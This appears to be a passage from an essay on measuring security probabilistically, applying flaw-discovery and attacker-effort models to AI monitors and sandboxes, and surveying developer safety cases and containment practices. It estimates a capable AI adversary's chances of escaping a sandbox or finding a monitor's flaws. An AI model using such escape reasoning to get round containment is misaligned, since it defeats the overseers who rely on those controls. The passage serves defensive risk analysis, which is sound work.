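The last factor is the chance that the defender has missed a given flaw. In Anderson's example it is 0.99, so ten million hours of work achieve almost nothing. The picture changes when the defender's hours exceed the time per flaw:

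| Defender's hours | Share of flaws fixed | Flaws the attacker can expect | Attacker's chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 1% | 0.99 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 0.37 | 31% |
| 3 billion | 95% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 billion | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.005% |

After the first billion hours, the defender has fixed most of the flaws, and each additional billion hours reduces the number of flaws the attacker can expect to find by a factor of about 2.7.

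Anderson considers three things that might help the defender. First, perhaps only 1% of the flaws matter for security, but the attacker would still need only 100,000 hours to find one, a hundredth of the defender's time. Second, one repair may remove many flaws at once, as when a new compiler eliminates a whole class of memory errors. Third, the security-critical part of the system could be made small enough for the defender to find all its flaws. Anderson doubted that companies selling operating systems would do this, because it would make applications harder to develop. A company building a monitor for its own use has less reason to worry about that.

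Under this formula, a smaller program helps the defender. Anderson's system has 35 million lines. Suppose a 50,000-line monitor has the same density of flaws, and the time to find each flaw shrinks in proportion to the code. The monitor would then have about 1,400 flaws, each taking 1.4 million hours to find. Before any repairs, the attacker would still find one flaw per 1,000 hours, because there are fewer flaws but each takes less time to find. But the defender's ten million hours would now be seven times the time per flaw, enough to remove all but about one of the 1,400. The attacker's expected finds would drop to about 0.001 per 1,000 hours.

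Cheap AI searches give both sides more hours. In Anderson's original example, multiplying both sides' hours by the same number has this effect:

| Both sides' hours multiplied by | Flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |

More searching for flaws helps the attacker at first, while most flaws remain unfixed, and helps the defender later, when few are left. On this model, AI could make attacks easier for a time and then much harder.

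Real flaws differ in difficulty, and Anderson notes that the full calculation involves sums of many exponentials. There is still a simple upper limit. For a flaw that takes T hours to find, the attacker's expected finds are at most (a/T) × exp(−d/T). This is largest when T equals d. Easier flaws are more likely to have been fixed already, and harder ones are less likely to turn up in the attacker's search. Whatever the mixture of difficulties,

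flaws the attacker can expect to find ≤ M × a / (2.718 × d)

Suppose the 50,000-line monitor has 16.5 flaws, the expected number at curl's density, and the defender searches for 1,000 times as long as the attacker. The attacker can then expect to find at most 0.006 flaws, so the chance of finding even one is at most 0.6%, however easy or hard the flaws are to find.

This limit assumes that each flaw is equally hard for both sides to find. If the attacker's method easily finds a flaw that the defender's method can't detect, more hours of the same defence won't help. The limit also assumes that the defender finishes before the attacker starts, fixes every flaw and introduces no new ones.

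### What pure worst-case reasoning costs

Suppose one filter misses one dangerous command in 100 and another misses one in 10,000. A determined adversary can get some command past either filter, so both count as insecure under worst-case reasoning. But a developer who has to use one of them still needs to know that the second is better.

Worst-case reasoning also gives no point at which to stop adding safeguards. Herley observes that a new attack, or even speculation about one, can justify adding a safeguard, but no observation can justify removing one. The list therefore only grows, and it can become impossible to follow. For example, using a different password for every account is enough to stop a break-in at one from affecting the others. But if the rule is treated as necessary, a person with 100 accounts and strong random passwords must memorise 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard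 as learning the first 1,362 digits of pi.

People who can't follow all the security advice they're given have to choose which to follow, and assuming the worst doesn't help them choose. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice was most important for ordinary users.

A developer can use even a rough probability to decide when to stop auditing. If an audit costs $100,000 and lowers the chance of an escape from 10% to 8%, it is worth paying for if an escape would cost more than $5 million. The developer may be unsure of all these numbers, but can see which of them the decision depends on.

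Worst-case reasoning also depends on assumptions about the adversary, because nothing could contain an adversary that could do anything. A proof that a sandbox has no holes assumes, for example, that the agent can't change how the processor works. Herley points out that a successful attack reveals when defenders have underestimated an attacker, but no event reveals when they have overestimated one, so excessive caution goes uncorrected. If a design depends on five independent assumptions that are each 95% likely to be true, an analysis that takes all five for granted leaves out the 23% chance that at least one is false.

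The best argument for worst-case reasoning is practical. Estimates for the 50,000-line monitor ranged from 15% to near certainty depending on two poorly known factors, and a developer who wants to release a model can pick a convenient number from that range. Assuming the worst removes this temptation. It also saves time when every plausible probability leads to the same decision. If closing an unused network connection takes five minutes, nobody needs to work out whether the chance of an agent using it is 1% or 90%.

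But choosing worst-case assumptions takes judgement as well. Critics of risk analysis complain that nobody has probabilities for many attacks. Herley replies that someone who justifies safeguards with untestable claims still has to decide which claims are plausible, which is just as subjective. Herley adds that adapting usually takes attackers time, effort or money, and that probabilistic methods are very useful once one assumes realistic limits on attackers' abilities, knowledge and resources.

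### Security measured by attacker effort

A developer can include the adversary's limits in the estimate by claiming that an adversary of a stated skill has at most a certain chance of success after a stated amount of effort.

In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) laid the groundwork for such claims by calling for measures like those in reliability engineering, such as the rate of breaches or the chance of completing a task without one, under stated conditions that include attack. They objected that the official security levels of the time reflected, at best, how many safeguards developers had built in. A system with a higher level might be expected to have fewer breaches, but they argued that nobody could infer its actual behaviour from the level.

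Reliability engineers usually count failures per hour of operation. This measure works poorly for security, because a year without failures is not evidence that a system is secure if nobody attacked it. Researchers therefore suggested measuring the attacker's effort instead of time. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, a Chalmers University thesis, describes effort as a complex variable, because it has to reflect the attacker's education, skill and experience.

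Experiments with real attackers followed. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reported a pilot experiment, arguing that people need to measure and predict security because guaranteeing it completely is rarely feasible. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) described two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and reward.

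In 1997 Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson used data from such experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then try standard attacks, and finally have to invent new ones. They expected few breaches in the first and last phases. In the middle phase, the times between breaches roughly followed an exponential distribution, as random failures of a machine often do. If m is the average effort per breach, then

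P(breach within effort E) = 1 − exp(−E/m)

Suppose a group of testers spends 1,000 hours attacking a sandbox and breaks out four times, so m, the average time per breakout, is 250 hours. Someone of the same skill has a 33% chance of breaking out within 100 hours. A model that does ten hours of a tester's work in one hour has a 98% chance in the same 100 hours.

The formula assumes that a way out exists. If that is uncertain, it becomes

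P(breach) = P(exploitable flaw) × (1 − exp(−s × E/m))

where s is the adversary's speed compared with the testers. Suppose a sandbox has a 20% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, which a tester would need 1,000 hours to find on average. After 100 hours, an adversary as fast as the testers has a 2% chance of breaking out. One that is ten times as fast has a 13% chance, and one that is 100 times as fast has a 20% chance. Any further increase in speed makes almost no difference.

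This treats skill as speed alone. A more skilled adversary may also be able to exploit flaws that the testers considered harmless, which would raise the 20% itself. The exponential formula fits attackers who use known techniques, but a model that invents techniques is in Jonsson and Olovsson's third phase, which has the least data.

Unlike an unconditional "5%", a conditional claim also lets readers tell when it no longer applies. "A model no more capable than this one, without access to the source code, has at most a 5% chance of escaping within 1,000 hours" stops applying when the developer installs a more capable model or the source code leaks.

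### What rules and developers ask for

The European Union asks for something close to a probability. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies should manage the most serious risks from their models. Its chairs, in a statement published on *AI Act Documents*, describe it as one way for providers of the most advanced models to meet part of their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

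According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a provider that follows the code has to identify a model's potential systemic risks before a major release and gauge how likely and how severe each one is. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable and reduce it if not. A provider can't do this if it treats every possible failure as certain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses such risks in the models it has released and, in some cases, the risk that models used only by its staff get round oversight.

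OpenAI has also begun to adopt safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. This is a weaker standard than Schneider's, and it requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. 卜's Chinese news report on these guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, says that OpenAI wants a second team member to write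 a dissent that looks for gaps in the argument and independently assesses the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent, and any senior reviewer can veto the run.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's layers of defence from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it considers alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) too unreliable to be the only protection against harm. Its strongest models continually attack the containment. This addresses the worry that the adversary is more skilled than the people in older data.

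Some of these measures come from assuming the worst about a single component. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If the control system fails, the output of frontier models stops too, so OpenAI can choose a safe response without estimating how often the system will fail.

Other measures can't work without a judgement of probability. The September guidelines require a plan for pausing all affected training if a newly found problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. Curl had about 58 vulnerabilities from January to mid-October 2026. If a sandbox depended on one component with a similar record, pausing for every flaw would interrupt training more than once a week. OpenAI will have to decide which flaws are serious enough to justify a pause, which requires estimating how likely it is that the model could reach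 and use them.
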